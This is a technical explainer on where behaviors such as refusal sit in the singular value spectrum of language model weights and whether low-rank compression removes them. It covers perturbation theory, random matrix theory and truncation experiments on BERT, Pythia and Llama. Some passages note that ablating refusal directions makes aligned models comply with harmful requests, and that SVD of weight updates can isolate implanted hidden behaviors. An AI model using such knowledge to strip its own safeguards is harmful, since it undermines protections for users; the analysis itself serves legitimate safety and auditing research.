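# Where behaviors live in the singular value spectrum of language model weights

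## Singular values, truncation and the question at issue

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most of what the model has learned is stored in its weight matrices, large tables of numbers that turn the result of one step of the computation into the input of the next. These matrices take up a lot of memory. Low-rank compression shrinks them by sorting the directions in which a matrix acts from strongest to weakest and discarding the weakest. Developers then tend to judge the smaller model by averages, such as its accuracy across a benchmark or how well it predicts ordinary text.

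A model's average performance can hold steady while it loses a rare behavior, and refusal is an obvious candidate. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as for help with building a weapon, but these requests are rare in the text used to compute the averages. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reported that deleting or rounding a network's weights preserved overall accuracy but reduced accuracy on infrequent examples. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) raised a similar concern about the weak directions of weight matrices. It found that in BERT, an early language model, these directions mattered little before training on a question-answering task but a lot afterwards, and it warned that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment. That warning is an extrapolation, because the paper did not measure refusal or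 any other safety behavior. Testing it requires a precise definition of a "weak direction".

### Splitting a matrix into directions

For each token it reads, the model computes at every layer an activation, a vector x that typically has thousands of entries. A weight matrix W maps this vector to another one, Wx. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any such matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

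W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each piece has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a singular value σᵢ, which acts as a gain. Piece i multiplies the component of an activation x along vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The input directions are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions. The directions with the largest singular values form the top of the spectrum, and those with the smallest form the tail.

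When two singular values are equal, the matrix does not determine their individual directions, because rotating the pair within its plane gives an equally valid decomposition. When the values are merely close, a tiny change in W can thoroughly mix the directions. A claim about the 3,017th singular direction of a large weight matrix therefore means little, but a claim about the lowest tenth of its directions as a group can be quite reliable.

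Truncation to rank k keeps the first k pieces and sets every later singular value to zero. It can save memory because a rank-k matrix with N rows and M columns factors into two thin matrices, which together hold k(N + M) numbers instead of NM. For a square matrix, this saves memory only if k is below half the full rank. *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization* (Hsu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of keeping the largest 30 percent of the singular values, which removes about 40 percent of the parameters. If one side of the matrix is four times as long as the other, as with many matrices in language models, truncation saves memory once k is below 80 percent of the full rank.

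The case for cutting in this order is based on the Eckart–Young theorem, which Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. The spectral energy of W is the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries. The theorem states that, among all matrices of rank k, the truncated SVD has the smallest total squared difference from W, and that this difference equals the energy of the discarded directions. Its size depends on how unevenly the energy is spread across directions. A common measure of this spread is the stable rank, the spectral energy divided by the largest squared singular value. As Mingxue Xu (2026) explains in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, the stable rank ranges from 1, when a single direction holds all the energy, to the full rank, when all singular values are equal.

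### Error in the weights and error in behavior

Eckart–Young concerns the entries of W. The rest of the model receives only Wx. Write Wₖ for the truncated matrix; because the output directions are perpendicular, the average squared error in the output comes to

average of ‖Wx − Wₖx‖² = sum over i > k of σᵢ² × average of (vᵢ·x)²

Plain truncation ranks directions by the first factor, σᵢ, and ignores the second, which is how strongly real activations point along vᵢ. A low-gain direction that activations use heavily can contribute more to the output than a high-gain direction they hardly touch. (Activation-aware truncation, a family of compression methods, addresses this by minimizing the error on sample inputs.)

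A small error in a model's output can cause a large change in its behavior. Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives the example of a sentence about pouring milk into something, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely continuations. Raising the model's scores for both words by the same amount does not affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in the difference between the scores can reverse it. Refusal may well be similarly sensitive, since a reply often depends on whether its opening words begin a refusal or an answer. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) makes a related argument about encoders that condense long prompts. Training an encoder only to reconstruct content does not reward it for keeping the few features on which refusal depends. SVD truncation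 also has a reconstruction objective, which is cruder because it involves no text.

### A small learned component, placed in two ways

The 3×3 matrix W = diag(10, 5, 0) multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the second by 5 and the third by 0. Suppose that further training adds one component of size 0.5, and that some behavior depends on it.

If the component lies along the third axis, the result is diag(10, 5, 0.5). The learned component has the smallest singular value, so truncation to rank 2 deletes it. This changes the weights very little. The matrix has a Frobenius norm of √(100 + 25 + 0.25) ≈ 11.19, so the relative error is 0.5/11.19, or about 4.5 percent, and the share of spectral energy lost is 0.2 percent. For an activation of (0, 0, 20), however, the output drops from 10 to 0.

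If the same component lies along the first axis, the matrix becomes diag(10.5, 5, 0). Truncation to rank 2 changes nothing, because the learned component has merged into the strongest direction. The component also survives truncation intact if it takes its input from the third axis and adds its output to the first. The top singular value then rises from 10 to about 10.01, and its input direction tilts by roughly three degrees.

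In all of these cases, training made a rank-one change of the same size. The change's position relative to the directions W already had determined what truncation did to it. Real matrices are noisier, with a bulk of singular values like those of a random matrix. Perturbation theory bounds how far a small change can move these singular values.

### Three spectra

The example involves two decompositions, one of the finished weights W and one of the fine-tuning update ΔW, which is W minus the base model's weights. ΔW has a single nonzero singular value, 0.5, wherever the learned component lies. The component is therefore at the top of ΔW even when it is in the tail of W.

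*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured how a fine-tuning update relates to the pretrained weights W in a real model. The LoRA method freezes W and trains an update ΔW = BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows, so the update has rank at most r. The paper examined one attention matrix from the 48th layer of GPT-3 and an update of rank 4. The pretrained matrix had size 61.95 (the square root of its spectral energy) and the update 6.91. The part of W that runs between the update's four input directions and its four output directions had size 0.32, compared with 21.67 for W's own top four directions and 0.02 for random ones. Training had avoided W's top singular directions and amplified connections that were already weakly present.

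The strongest direction of the update should land in roughly the top 3 percent of the merged matrix's singular values, not in the tail. The update has a size of 6.91 spread over four directions, so the strongest has a gain of at least 3.45. At most about 320 of the merged matrix's 12,288 singular values can be that large without exceeding its total energy. Training can therefore make directions that are weak in W prominent in the merged matrix.

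A third spectrum is that of the activations' covariance matrix, which is the average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ over many tokens, where x is a token's activation and x̄ is the mean activation. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along the corresponding eigenvector. This spectrum usually falls off much faster than that of the weights. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes current models as having high-rank weights and low-rank features, and *Lillama* (2024) also found activations to be closer to low-rank than weights.

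Much talk of "low-rank" safety behavior concerns this third space. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) cites work by Arditi and colleagues, who identified refusal directions in activation space whose removal makes an aligned model comply with harmful requests. Refusal is therefore low-dimensional, in the sense that a few numbers per layer largely control it, but the singular values involved need not be small. The gain that W applies to a unit direction d is the square root of the sum of σᵢ²(vᵢ·d)², which can be anything from the smallest gain to the largest, depending on how d lines up with the input directions. A low-dimensional behavior can also sit at the top of a spectrum. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviors, where truncating ΔW to its single largest direction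 isolated the implanted behavior.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

The idea that compression removes rare or safety-relevant behavior first can mean at least three things:

- (a) The behavior lies mostly in the tail of W, the weights of the finished model.
- (b) The behavior lies mostly in the tail of ΔW, the change made by fine-tuning.
- (c) Truncating W damages the behavior sooner than it damages general ability.

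One of these claims can be true when another is false. With the 0.5 component on the third axis, (a) is true and (b) is false. The reverse holds if training adds 2 along the second axis and 0.5 along the first, and the behavior depends on the 0.5, because the behavior is then in the tail of ΔW but at the top of W. Claim (c) is about the order in which things break, and it could be true because refusal is fragile, even if refusal is not in the tail of any spectrum.

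The natural test of (a) is to zero the finished model's lowest singular values and measure the behavior. The result supports (a) if the behavior collapses and removing as many directions from elsewhere in the spectrum does less harm. If the behavior survives, the result refutes (a).

If a model's performance collapses after singular values are removed, the model depends on what was removed, but training did not necessarily store the behavior there. An experiment in the appendix of Staats and colleagues illustrates this. They trained two small image classifiers, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and then removed 80 percent of the singular value mass from those two layers in each. The fully trained network's accuracy fell only from 53.5 to 50 percent, while the partly frozen network's fell from 46 percent to random guessing. Training had not changed the frozen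 layers, but the later layers had adapted to their specific random weights.

To test (b), the experimenter keeps the base weights and adds only the top k directions of ΔW. Removing the tail of ΔW would support (b) if it weakened the behavior but left the rest of what fine-tuning taught intact. If the top few directions are enough to reproduce the behavior, (b) is false. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) makes a claim of this form about spurious shortcuts in classification tasks. The claim is about ordering: truncating the smaller-gain part of ΔW preferentially removes the shortcut, regardless of the raw singular values. The paper adds that the same procedure might remove safety alignment, if it is separable in the same way. However, dropping any part of ΔW moves the model back towards its base, so everything learned in fine-tuning may weaken somewhat. LoRA adds another complication,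 because ΔW then has no tail beyond rank r. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found exactly as many non-negligible singular values as the chosen rank in safety training with LoRA, so "the tail" of such an update can only mean the weaker of those r directions.

Version (c) needs a measure of general ability, usually perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Task accuracy is the main alternative, and it permits a more direct comparison. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, divide a compressed model's accuracy on a group of questions by its accuracy before compression, then subtract the same ratio for the whole dataset. A negative difference,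 or shift, means that the group lost a larger share of its accuracy than the dataset as a whole. They designed the measure to compare rare and common facts under pruning and quantization (storing weights at lower precision), and found that mostly the common facts lost relatively more. The same measure can be applied to refusal. If truncation leaves a model with 90 percent of its accuracy and 60 percent of its original refusals, refusal has a shift of −30 points. Version (c) predicts negative shifts at mild truncation, so shifts that are positive or near zero would count against it.

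Whichever version is at stake, a result means little without something to compare it with. The comparisons that matter most are these:

- Random directions, equal in number to those removed from the tail. They show whether the tail is special or whether any loss of rank would do the same. They usually carry more energy than the tail does, so a stricter version also matches the size of the change. Weilun Xu compared each change along the smallest directions with random changes rescaled to the same length.
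- Top directions, again equal in number. Removing them normally hurts everything, and the useful information is whether the behavior falls faster or slower than the model's other abilities. Sun and Troitskii ran this test on ΔW by keeping only the bottom k directions, alongside a random selection of k.
- Equal loss of general ability. A model that can no longer write sentences also no longer writes refusals, so the behavior has to be compared across models that have lost the same amount of perplexity or accuracy. Sun and Troitskii count only reductions that cost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy.
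- The same cut before fine-tuning. If the base model needs the tail just as much, the tail's importance has nothing to do with what fine-tuning added.

Tests of refusal also need to include harmless prompts. A damaged model may refuse everything or produce gibberish that a poor scoring rule counts as refusal. In either case, the measured refusal rate would be high even though the model could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

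## What perturbation theory says about a small learned change

Suppose further training turns a weight matrix W into W + E, where E is the small change that some behavior depends on. E may be the whole fine-tuning update ΔW or only the relevant part of it. Matrix perturbation theory limits how far the singular values and directions of W + E can be from those of W. The size of E here is its spectral norm ‖E‖, which is its largest singular value and so the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

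### How far the singular values can move

Weyl's inequality limits the movement of the singular values:

|σᵢ(W + E) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖E‖ for every i

For example, if truncation discards every singular value below 2 and ‖E‖ is 0.3, only values that started between 1.7 and 2.3 can cross the cutoff. In the earlier 3×3 example, the added component shifted a singular value by the full amount Weyl's limit allows when it lay along the first or third axis, but by far less when it connected the two.

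A second limit applies when E has rank one. The i-th singular value of W + E then lies between the (i+1)-th and (i−1)-th singular values of W, a fact that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) use in their proofs in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. In a matrix with thousands of singular values, these neighbors are nearly equal, so a rank-one change of any size barely moves almost all of the values. The exceptions are the largest, which can rise far because it has no neighbor above it, and the smallest, which can fall far. Training can therefore add a behavior without visibly changing a plot of the whole spectrum.

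### How far the directions can turn

Singular directions are much less stable than singular values. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) illustrates this with the matrix diag(1 + ε, 1 − ε), whose strongest direction is the first axis. Adding a matrix with rows (−ε, ε) and (ε, ε) gives a matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The singular values are still 1 + ε and 1 − ε, but the strongest direction is now the diagonal, 45 degrees from the first axis, however small ε is. The direction turned so far because the added matrix, with a norm of about 1.4ε, was nearly as large as the gap of 2ε between the two singular values.

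Two theorems turn this observation into a general rule. As *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) explains, the Davis–Kahan theorem concerns symmetric matrices, and Wedin's theorem is its analogue for the input and output directions of rectangular ones. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give a convenient version for the space spanned by the top k directions:

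sin(angle) ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

The angle is the largest one between the old space and the new space. The original theorem has no factor of 2, but its denominator is the gap between an old singular value, σₖ, and a new one, the (k+1)-th of W + E. By Weyl's inequality, the new value is at most ‖E‖ above the old σₖ₊₁. If the old gap, σₖ − σₖ₊₁, is more than twice ‖E‖, the denominator is therefore more than half the old gap, which gives the factor of 2. Otherwise, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the bound holds trivially, since no sine exceeds 1.

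The same bound applies to the tail, because the tail consists of every direction perpendicular to the top k directions. If the top k tilt by six degrees as a group, the remaining directions also tilt by six degrees as a group.

Suppose a matrix has 1,000 singular values, with 900 spaced evenly between 2 and 10 and 100 spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and ‖E‖ is 0.05. Within each range, neighboring values are about 0.01 apart. For a single direction, the bound is 2 × 0.05/0.01 = 10, which permits any rotation. For the lowest 100 directions as a group, the relevant gap is the one between 1 and 2, so the bound is 2 × 0.05/1 = 0.1. The group as a whole therefore turns by less than six degrees, although the directions within it may mix completely.

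The bound is not too loose in the worst case. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, construct an example in which the top group has strength 3 and everything else has strength 1. A change that lowers the top group to just under 2 and raises some of the others to 2 replaces the top group with a perpendicular one. The norm of this change is barely more than half the gap.

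The spectrum of a real weight matrix usually has no gap at the desired cutoff. Suppose the 1,000 singular values lie evenly between 0 and 10 and truncation removes the lowest tenth, those below 1. The gap at the cutoff is then only 0.01, and the bound for the group is as uninformative as the bound for a single direction. But the mixing happens mostly near the cutoff. The proof in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* also works for groups of old and new directions that are not counterparts, provided an interval separates their singular values. The overlap between old directions below 1 and new directions above 2 is then at most ‖E‖/(2 − 1) = 0.05, so no old direction in the lowest tenth can have more than 0.25 percent of its squared length among the new directions above 2. The lowest tenth is therefore a meaningful group even without a gap at the cutoff.

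Language models contain such near-ties. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies the vectors that represent words in word2vec, an early word-embedding method, and in Google's Gemma 2B. For a small taxonomy of organisms, its theory predicts that one strong direction separates animals from plants, and that the next two, which are equally strong, together separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Noise in the word statistics can blend these tied directions, so a measured direction may partly separate birds from fish and partly separate flowers from trees, but the plane the two span is still well defined.

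Random changes usually do less harm than the theorems allow. O'Rourke and colleagues simulated a 400×400 matrix of rank 2 with a gap of 8 between its two singular values and added random entries of +1 and −1. This noise has a norm of about 40, so the bound on the sine of the rotation angle is 10, which permits any rotation. In the simulations, the sine was almost always below 0.2. Their explanation is that noise can disturb a rank-2 matrix only through the few dimensions in which the matrix acts. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) extends such results to cases where the gap is far smaller than the singular values. Neither result carries over directly to fine-tuning, because pretrained weights have close to full rank and training does not choose E at random.

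### The spectrum of a matrix without structure

To recognize a learned direction in W + E, one has to know what the spectrum would look like without any learning. Developers initialize weight matrices with independent random entries, and for large matrices of this kind the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values. Take a matrix whose shorter side is m and whose longer side is n, with entries of mean zero and standard deviation s. Staats and colleagues write the edges of the distribution as

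σ̃(1 − √(m/n)) and σ̃(1 + √(m/n)), with σ̃ = s√n

Almost all of the singular values lie between these edges and form the bulk. If one side of the matrix is four times as long as the other, √(m/n) is 0.5, and the bulk runs from 0.5σ̃ to 1.5σ̃. A 4,096 × 16,384 matrix with s = 0.02 has σ̃ = 2.56 and a bulk from 1.28 to 3.84. For a square matrix, the bulk runs from 0 to 2σ̃. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with the same s has σ̃ = 1.28 and a bulk from 0 to 2.56.

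In a square matrix, the singular values are most crowded near zero. The lowest tenth of the directions holds less than 0.1 percent of the spectral energy, and the lower half holds about 11 percent. In the 4-to-1 matrix, the weakest direction has a third of the gain of the strongest, so cutting the same share of the weakest directions removes much more of the energy.

The lower edge also determines whether small outliers can exist. In the 4-to-1 matrix, a singular value of 0.3σ̃ lies clearly below the bulk, and chance alone would not produce it. In a square matrix, the bulk extends to zero, so no singular value can lie below it. Finding a learned direction at the bottom of a square matrix therefore requires evidence other than the singular values, such as an unusual alignment with the activations. Staats and colleagues found small outliers in some rectangular matrices of trained models.

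Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, worked out when an outlier appears below the bulk. In their model, the entries are random, but the variance along one direction on the shorter side is lower than along the others. The outlier appears only if this variance is less than 1 − √(m/n) of the normal level. In a 4-to-1 matrix, the variance has to fall below half the normal level, and in a square matrix, no reduction is enough. Reducing the variance along a direction on the longer side doesn't produce an outlier either. They tested the theory on a simulated 1,000 × 2,000 matrix in which one direction had a tenth of the normal variance. In units of σ̃, the lower edge of the bulk was at 0.293, the predicted outlier was at 0.211, and the simulated outlier was at 0.209.

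Adding a component to a matrix can also produce a small outlier as a by-product. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi consider a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, and add a rank-one component of strength θ. One singular value rises and another falls, to 1.618 and 0.618 when θ = 1. The new component connects one input direction to one output direction, and this connection depends almost entirely on the larger value. If truncation removes the smaller one, the connection strengthens from 1 to about 1.17. An outlier in the tail is therefore evidence that training changed something, but the behavior may depend on another part of the spectrum.

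### When a learned direction stands out from the bulk

The closest case to this question is a rank-one component added to a random matrix. Let X be a large square random matrix, scaled so that σ̃ = 1 and the bulk of its singular values ends at 2. Add θuvᵀ, which has gain θ and whose input direction v and output direction u are unrelated to X. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the outcome depends on whether θ exceeds a threshold, which is 1 for a square matrix.

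Above the threshold, one singular value leaves the bulk and settles at θ + 1/θ. Its input direction has a squared overlap of 1 − 1/θ² with v, and its output direction has the same squared overlap with u. A squared overlap of 1 means the directions coincide.

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the added direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
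| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

With θ = 2, the component is plainly visible as an outlier at 2.5, which is higher than θ because the random matrix adds some output of its own. Even so, a quarter of the squared length of v lies along other singular directions. In rectangular matrices, the threshold is lower and the squared overlap differs between the two sides. For a 4-to-1 matrix, the threshold is about 0.71σ̃, and a component of strength σ̃ has a squared overlap of 0.6 on the shorter side and 0.375 on the longer one.

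Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, and its singular directions have essentially no overlap with u or v. The random matrix already has gains of up to 2, and the added component is too weak to produce a larger one. An input along v still produces the extra output along u, but the component is spread across the bulk, and no single singular direction carries a noticeable share of it.

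The theory of Gaussian matrices also gives the effect of truncation on a component far below the threshold. Before truncation, the component adds θ to the output along u for an input along v. On average, the share of this extra output that survives equals the share of spectral energy in the directions kept. (This follows from Stein's lemma, an integration-by-parts formula for Gaussian variables.) Removing the lowest tenth of the directions of a square matrix therefore weakens the component by less than 0.1 percent, and removing the lower half weakens it by about 11 percent. A weak behavior of this kind is in neither the top nor the tail, so version (a) of the hypothesis, which places the behavior mostly in the tail of W, is false for it.

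The same component can be easy to find in ΔW, which does not contain the bulk of the pretrained weights. Suppose that θ = 0.5 and that the rest of ΔW is random, with σ̃ = 0.05. The component is below the threshold of 1 in the finished weights, but it is ten times the threshold of 0.05 in ΔW, where it appears as an outlier at about 0.505, far above a bulk that ends at 0.1. The outlier's singular vector has a squared overlap of 0.99 with the added direction.

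In a real update, the other things learned in fine-tuning obscure a component more than noise does. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for this case. It assumes that every training example pushes an unintended trait, such as a persona, in one fixed direction with average strength α, and that the intended task has total size t, spread about evenly over r directions. With enough examples, the product of the overlaps between ΔW's top input and output directions and those of the trait is at least 1 − 2t/(α√r). If t is a fifth of α and r is 16, the product is at least 0.9. The bound depends on the trait outweighing the task, so it applies to traits at the top of ΔW but not to weaker ones.

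Whether the threshold matters depends on the matrix. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) applied it to a matrix with about ten rows, each listing the changes that one training step made to all of a model's roughly 100 million parameters. The smallest singular value was at least 12, far above the threshold of at most about 1.5. Xu expects the threshold to matter when analyzing single layers, where the matrices have far fewer parameters per row.

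### How much of an output truncation removes

The formula in the previous section gave the average error that truncation causes in a layer's output. The loss for one particular output y = Wx follows from the same fact, that the output directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Write y as a sum c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …, where each coefficient cᵢ = uᵢ·y equals σᵢ(vᵢ·x). The squared length of y is then the sum of all cᵢ². Truncation to rank k deletes the terms after the k-th and leaves the others as they were, so

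lost share = (sum of cᵢ² over i > k) / (sum of all cᵢ²)

The matrix diag(10, 5, 0.5) maps the activation (0.1, 0.2, 4) to the output (1, 1, 2). Truncating the matrix to rank 2 removes only 0.2 percent of its spectral energy, but it sets the output's last coordinate to zero, which removes 67 percent of the output's squared length.

The formula also applies to a direction d in the output space that matters for a behavior, such as a refusal direction. If d is a unit vector, the share of its squared length that is lost is the sum of (uᵢ·d)² over the removed directions. When d is unrelated to the singular directions, each term averages 1/N, where N is the number of output dimensions. Removing half of the directions of a square matrix then removes half of d's squared length on average. With 4,096 dimensions, the loss would rarely differ from 50 percent by more than two or three percentage points.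 The remaining vector has about 71 percent of the original length and makes an angle of about 45 degrees with d. This loss could help explain weaker refusal in compressed models even if refusal has no special link to the tail.

This 50 percent and the 11 percent in the previous example come from the same cut but apply to different activations. The 50 percent applies when the layer's output points along d. To produce that output, the activation must have large components along the low-gain input directions to make up for their small gains. An activation with no such preference produces an output that consists mostly of high-gain directions. In a square random matrix, that output loses on average only 11 percent of its energy, which is the lower half's share of the spectral energy. How much truncation affects a behavior therefore depends on the activations that trigger it, which can't be determined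 from the singular values of W.

### From geometry to behavior

All of these results concern vectors and angles, and predicting what a model does from them requires further information. Suppose that truncation removes 0.25 percent of the squared length of an output vector of length 10, which leaves an error of length 0.5. If a later layer chooses between refusing and answering by comparing two scores, and the error changes their difference by 0.5, it can reverse a lead of 0.2 but not a lead of 3. The theorems don't include the size of this lead, so the same rotation of the tail could change one model's choice without changing another's.

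The results about thresholds and outliers also assume that the learned component is unrelated to the matrix it joins. If training strengthens one of W's existing pairs of singular directions, the component adds its full strength to that pair's singular value. For example, adding a component of strength 0.5 along the top pair of a random matrix raises the top singular value from 2 to 2.5, and the resulting singular directions match the component's exactly. The same component along unrelated directions would not produce a singular value outside the bulk. The LoRA update to GPT-3 falls between these cases, since it amplified weak connections already in W.

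The bulk of a trained matrix is not pure noise either. Staats and colleagues had to fit the Marchenko–Pastur edges to each matrix's own variance, partly because regularization, which keeps weights small during training, had strongly shrunk some of Llama's matrices. A singular value outside the fitted edges is good evidence of structure, but one inside them may still belong to a learned direction. The detection threshold shows that this can happen even with an ideal random matrix.

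Finally, each theorem covers one matrix, but a language model has hundreds. Fine-tuning can add a component below the threshold to many of them. If these components push the activations in the same direction, their effects add up across layers, and the behavior can be strong even though no single matrix shows an outlier.

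## Removing tenths of the spectrum in BERT, Pythia and Llama

Random matrix theory allows learned directions to sit at the bottom of a rectangular matrix's spectrum, but it cannot show whether trained language models have any there or use them. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for such directions in BERT and Llama-3.1-8B in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory*, the first version of *Small Singular Values Matter*. A February 2025 revision added Pythia-410M, a small open model, and the final version appeared at NeurIPS that year.

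All three models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the attention part, the query and key matrices determine which tokens draw on which others, and the value and attention-output matrices determine what passes between them. The feed-forward part has an up-projection, which expands each token's activation vector (to four times its length in BERT and Pythia), and a down-projection, which shrinks it back. Of these matrices, only the attention ones are square in BERT and Pythia.

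### Comparing trained matrices with random ones

Staats and colleagues compared trained weight matrices with random ones in several ways, using the random matrix as a baseline with zero information. They assumed that training left little trace where a trained matrix matches the random one, and inferred learning where the two differ.

The simplest comparison uses only the singular values. In BERT and Llama, query matrices commonly had singular values around 2.5, whereas the bulk of the singular values in a freshly initialized square matrix ends at 2. Attention-output matrices rarely had values that large. Outliers below the bulk appeared in the non-square matrices. The up-projection in BERT's first block had clear outliers on both sides of the bulk, and Pythia's up- and down-projections also had outliers at the low end.

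Staats and colleagues explain the difference by the singular values at the start of training. In a new rectangular matrix, unlike in a square one, every singular value is well above zero, so training can lower one to reduce the weight of its direction relative to the others. They expect small singular values to capture features this way especially in the later stages of training.

A second comparison uses the singular vectors, whose entries follow a normal distribution in a random matrix. For each vector, the researchers measured the largest gap between the distribution of its entries and the normal one, then simulated random vectors to find how often chance produces a gap that large. The vectors with the smallest singular values in BERT's up-projections departed clearly from randomness, as did the vectors at both ends of the spectrum in an attention-output matrix from Llama's 20th block.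 That matrix is square, so its singular values could not have revealed structure at the bottom of the spectrum. The test doesn't show whether the structure it detects is useful, and it can miss a learned direction whose entries happen to look normal.

The third comparison brings in the activations. Staats and colleagues ran BERT on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, and computed the main directions of the activations entering each layer. (They did not subtract the mean activation, so an offset shared by all tokens can appear as one of these directions.) For each input direction vₖ of the weight matrix, they then took the largest overlap with any activation direction fⱼ:

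Oₖ = maximum over j of vₖ·fⱼ

An overlap of 1 means the weight matrix and the activations share a direction exactly. In BERT's 768 dimensions, unrelated directions would give a maximum overlap of about 0.12 by chance. Overlaps were high for singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, including the small outliers of the up-projection, and low inside it. The value and attention-output matrices, whose spectra had stayed close to random, showed little overlap anywhere.

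This is good evidence that the small outliers are not noise, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them, because a tail direction's maximum is the same whether the activations vary the most or hardly at all along the matching direction.

### Deleting one tenth at a time in Pythia

To measure directly how much Pythia relies on each part of the spectrum, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix by size and split them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured how much the perplexity rose on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

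Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did substantial damage in every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, removing tenths further down the spectrum did steadily less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the up- and down-projections, however, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle, even though the smallest tenth has the least spectral energy. Both removals delete the same number of directions, so the difference is hard to explain by loss of rank alone.

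The final version of the paper adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how a direction with a small singular value can carry more information than one with a larger value. The earlier formula for output error shows one way this can happen. Suppose the bulk of an up-projection's singular values runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and training has lowered one singular value to 0.3. If activations typically have size 10 along that input direction, the resulting output has size 3. A direction from the middle of the bulk, with a singular value of 1 and activations of size 1, produces an output of size 1. Deleting the direction with singular value 0.3 therefore causes nine times as much squared error as deleting the other.

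The experiment measured perplexity on books, which is an average over ordinary prose. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from the feed-forward matrices worsened perplexity, so the removal harms common abilities too, and a developer who checks perplexity would notice at least some of the damage. The experiment gives no sign that the tail specializes in rare behaviors.

### Deleting before and after fine-tuning in BERT

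The claim about alignment comes from a different experiment, in which Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer BoolQ questions. They removed a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, before fine-tuning in one condition and after it in the other.

The largest tenth was about as important whether it was removed before or after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between five training runs, but when they removed it after, accuracy fell sharply. According to the abstract of the paper's final version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

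Hsu and colleagues had seen nearly the same thing in 2022. They fine-tuned BERT on STS-B, a task that asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, and then removed each tenth from all the layers at once:

| Group removed | Average singular value | Performance drop, plain SVD | Performance drop, weighted SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest) | 2.674 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 1.933 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 1.622 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
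| 4 | 1.381 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.176 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 0.828 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.671 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.519 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 (smallest) | 0.353 | 4.9% | 0.2% |

By these figures, the drop for group 10 ranks third, behind groups 1 and 2, though the paper's text describes it as being as large as the drop for group 2. It is still striking because group 10 holds roughly 0.6 percent of the spectral energy and group 2 roughly 19 percent, judging by the squares of the average singular values from plain SVD. Removing group 10 did nearly as much harm as groups 4 to 9 combined. The paper repeated the test on eight language tasks, and plain SVD usually showed a significant drop for group 10.

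The last column of the table uses the remedy Hsu and colleagues proposed. Their method estimates how sensitive the task's loss is to each weight by accumulating squared gradients over the training data. It then sums these estimates over each row of the matrix, which holds all the weights applied to one input coordinate, and scales the rows accordingly before the decomposition. With this weighting, the drop for group 10 almost disappears, although the method reconstructs the original weights less accurately.

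This result fits the explanation based on activations. For a single token, the gradient for a weight is the input coordinate multiplied by the error signal at the output. A row therefore counts as important partly because activations are large in its coordinate, and plain SVD ignores activation size. The weighted version moves heavily used directions up the ranking, and the directions that remain at the bottom are mostly dispensable.

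### Whether fine-tuning stores the task in the tail

Staats and colleagues conclude from the BERT experiment that small singular values become important only after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning refines a model mainly through the corresponding directions. They use this to reconcile Hsu and colleagues' result with reports of gains from removing small components, since those reports concerned models without additional fine-tuning.

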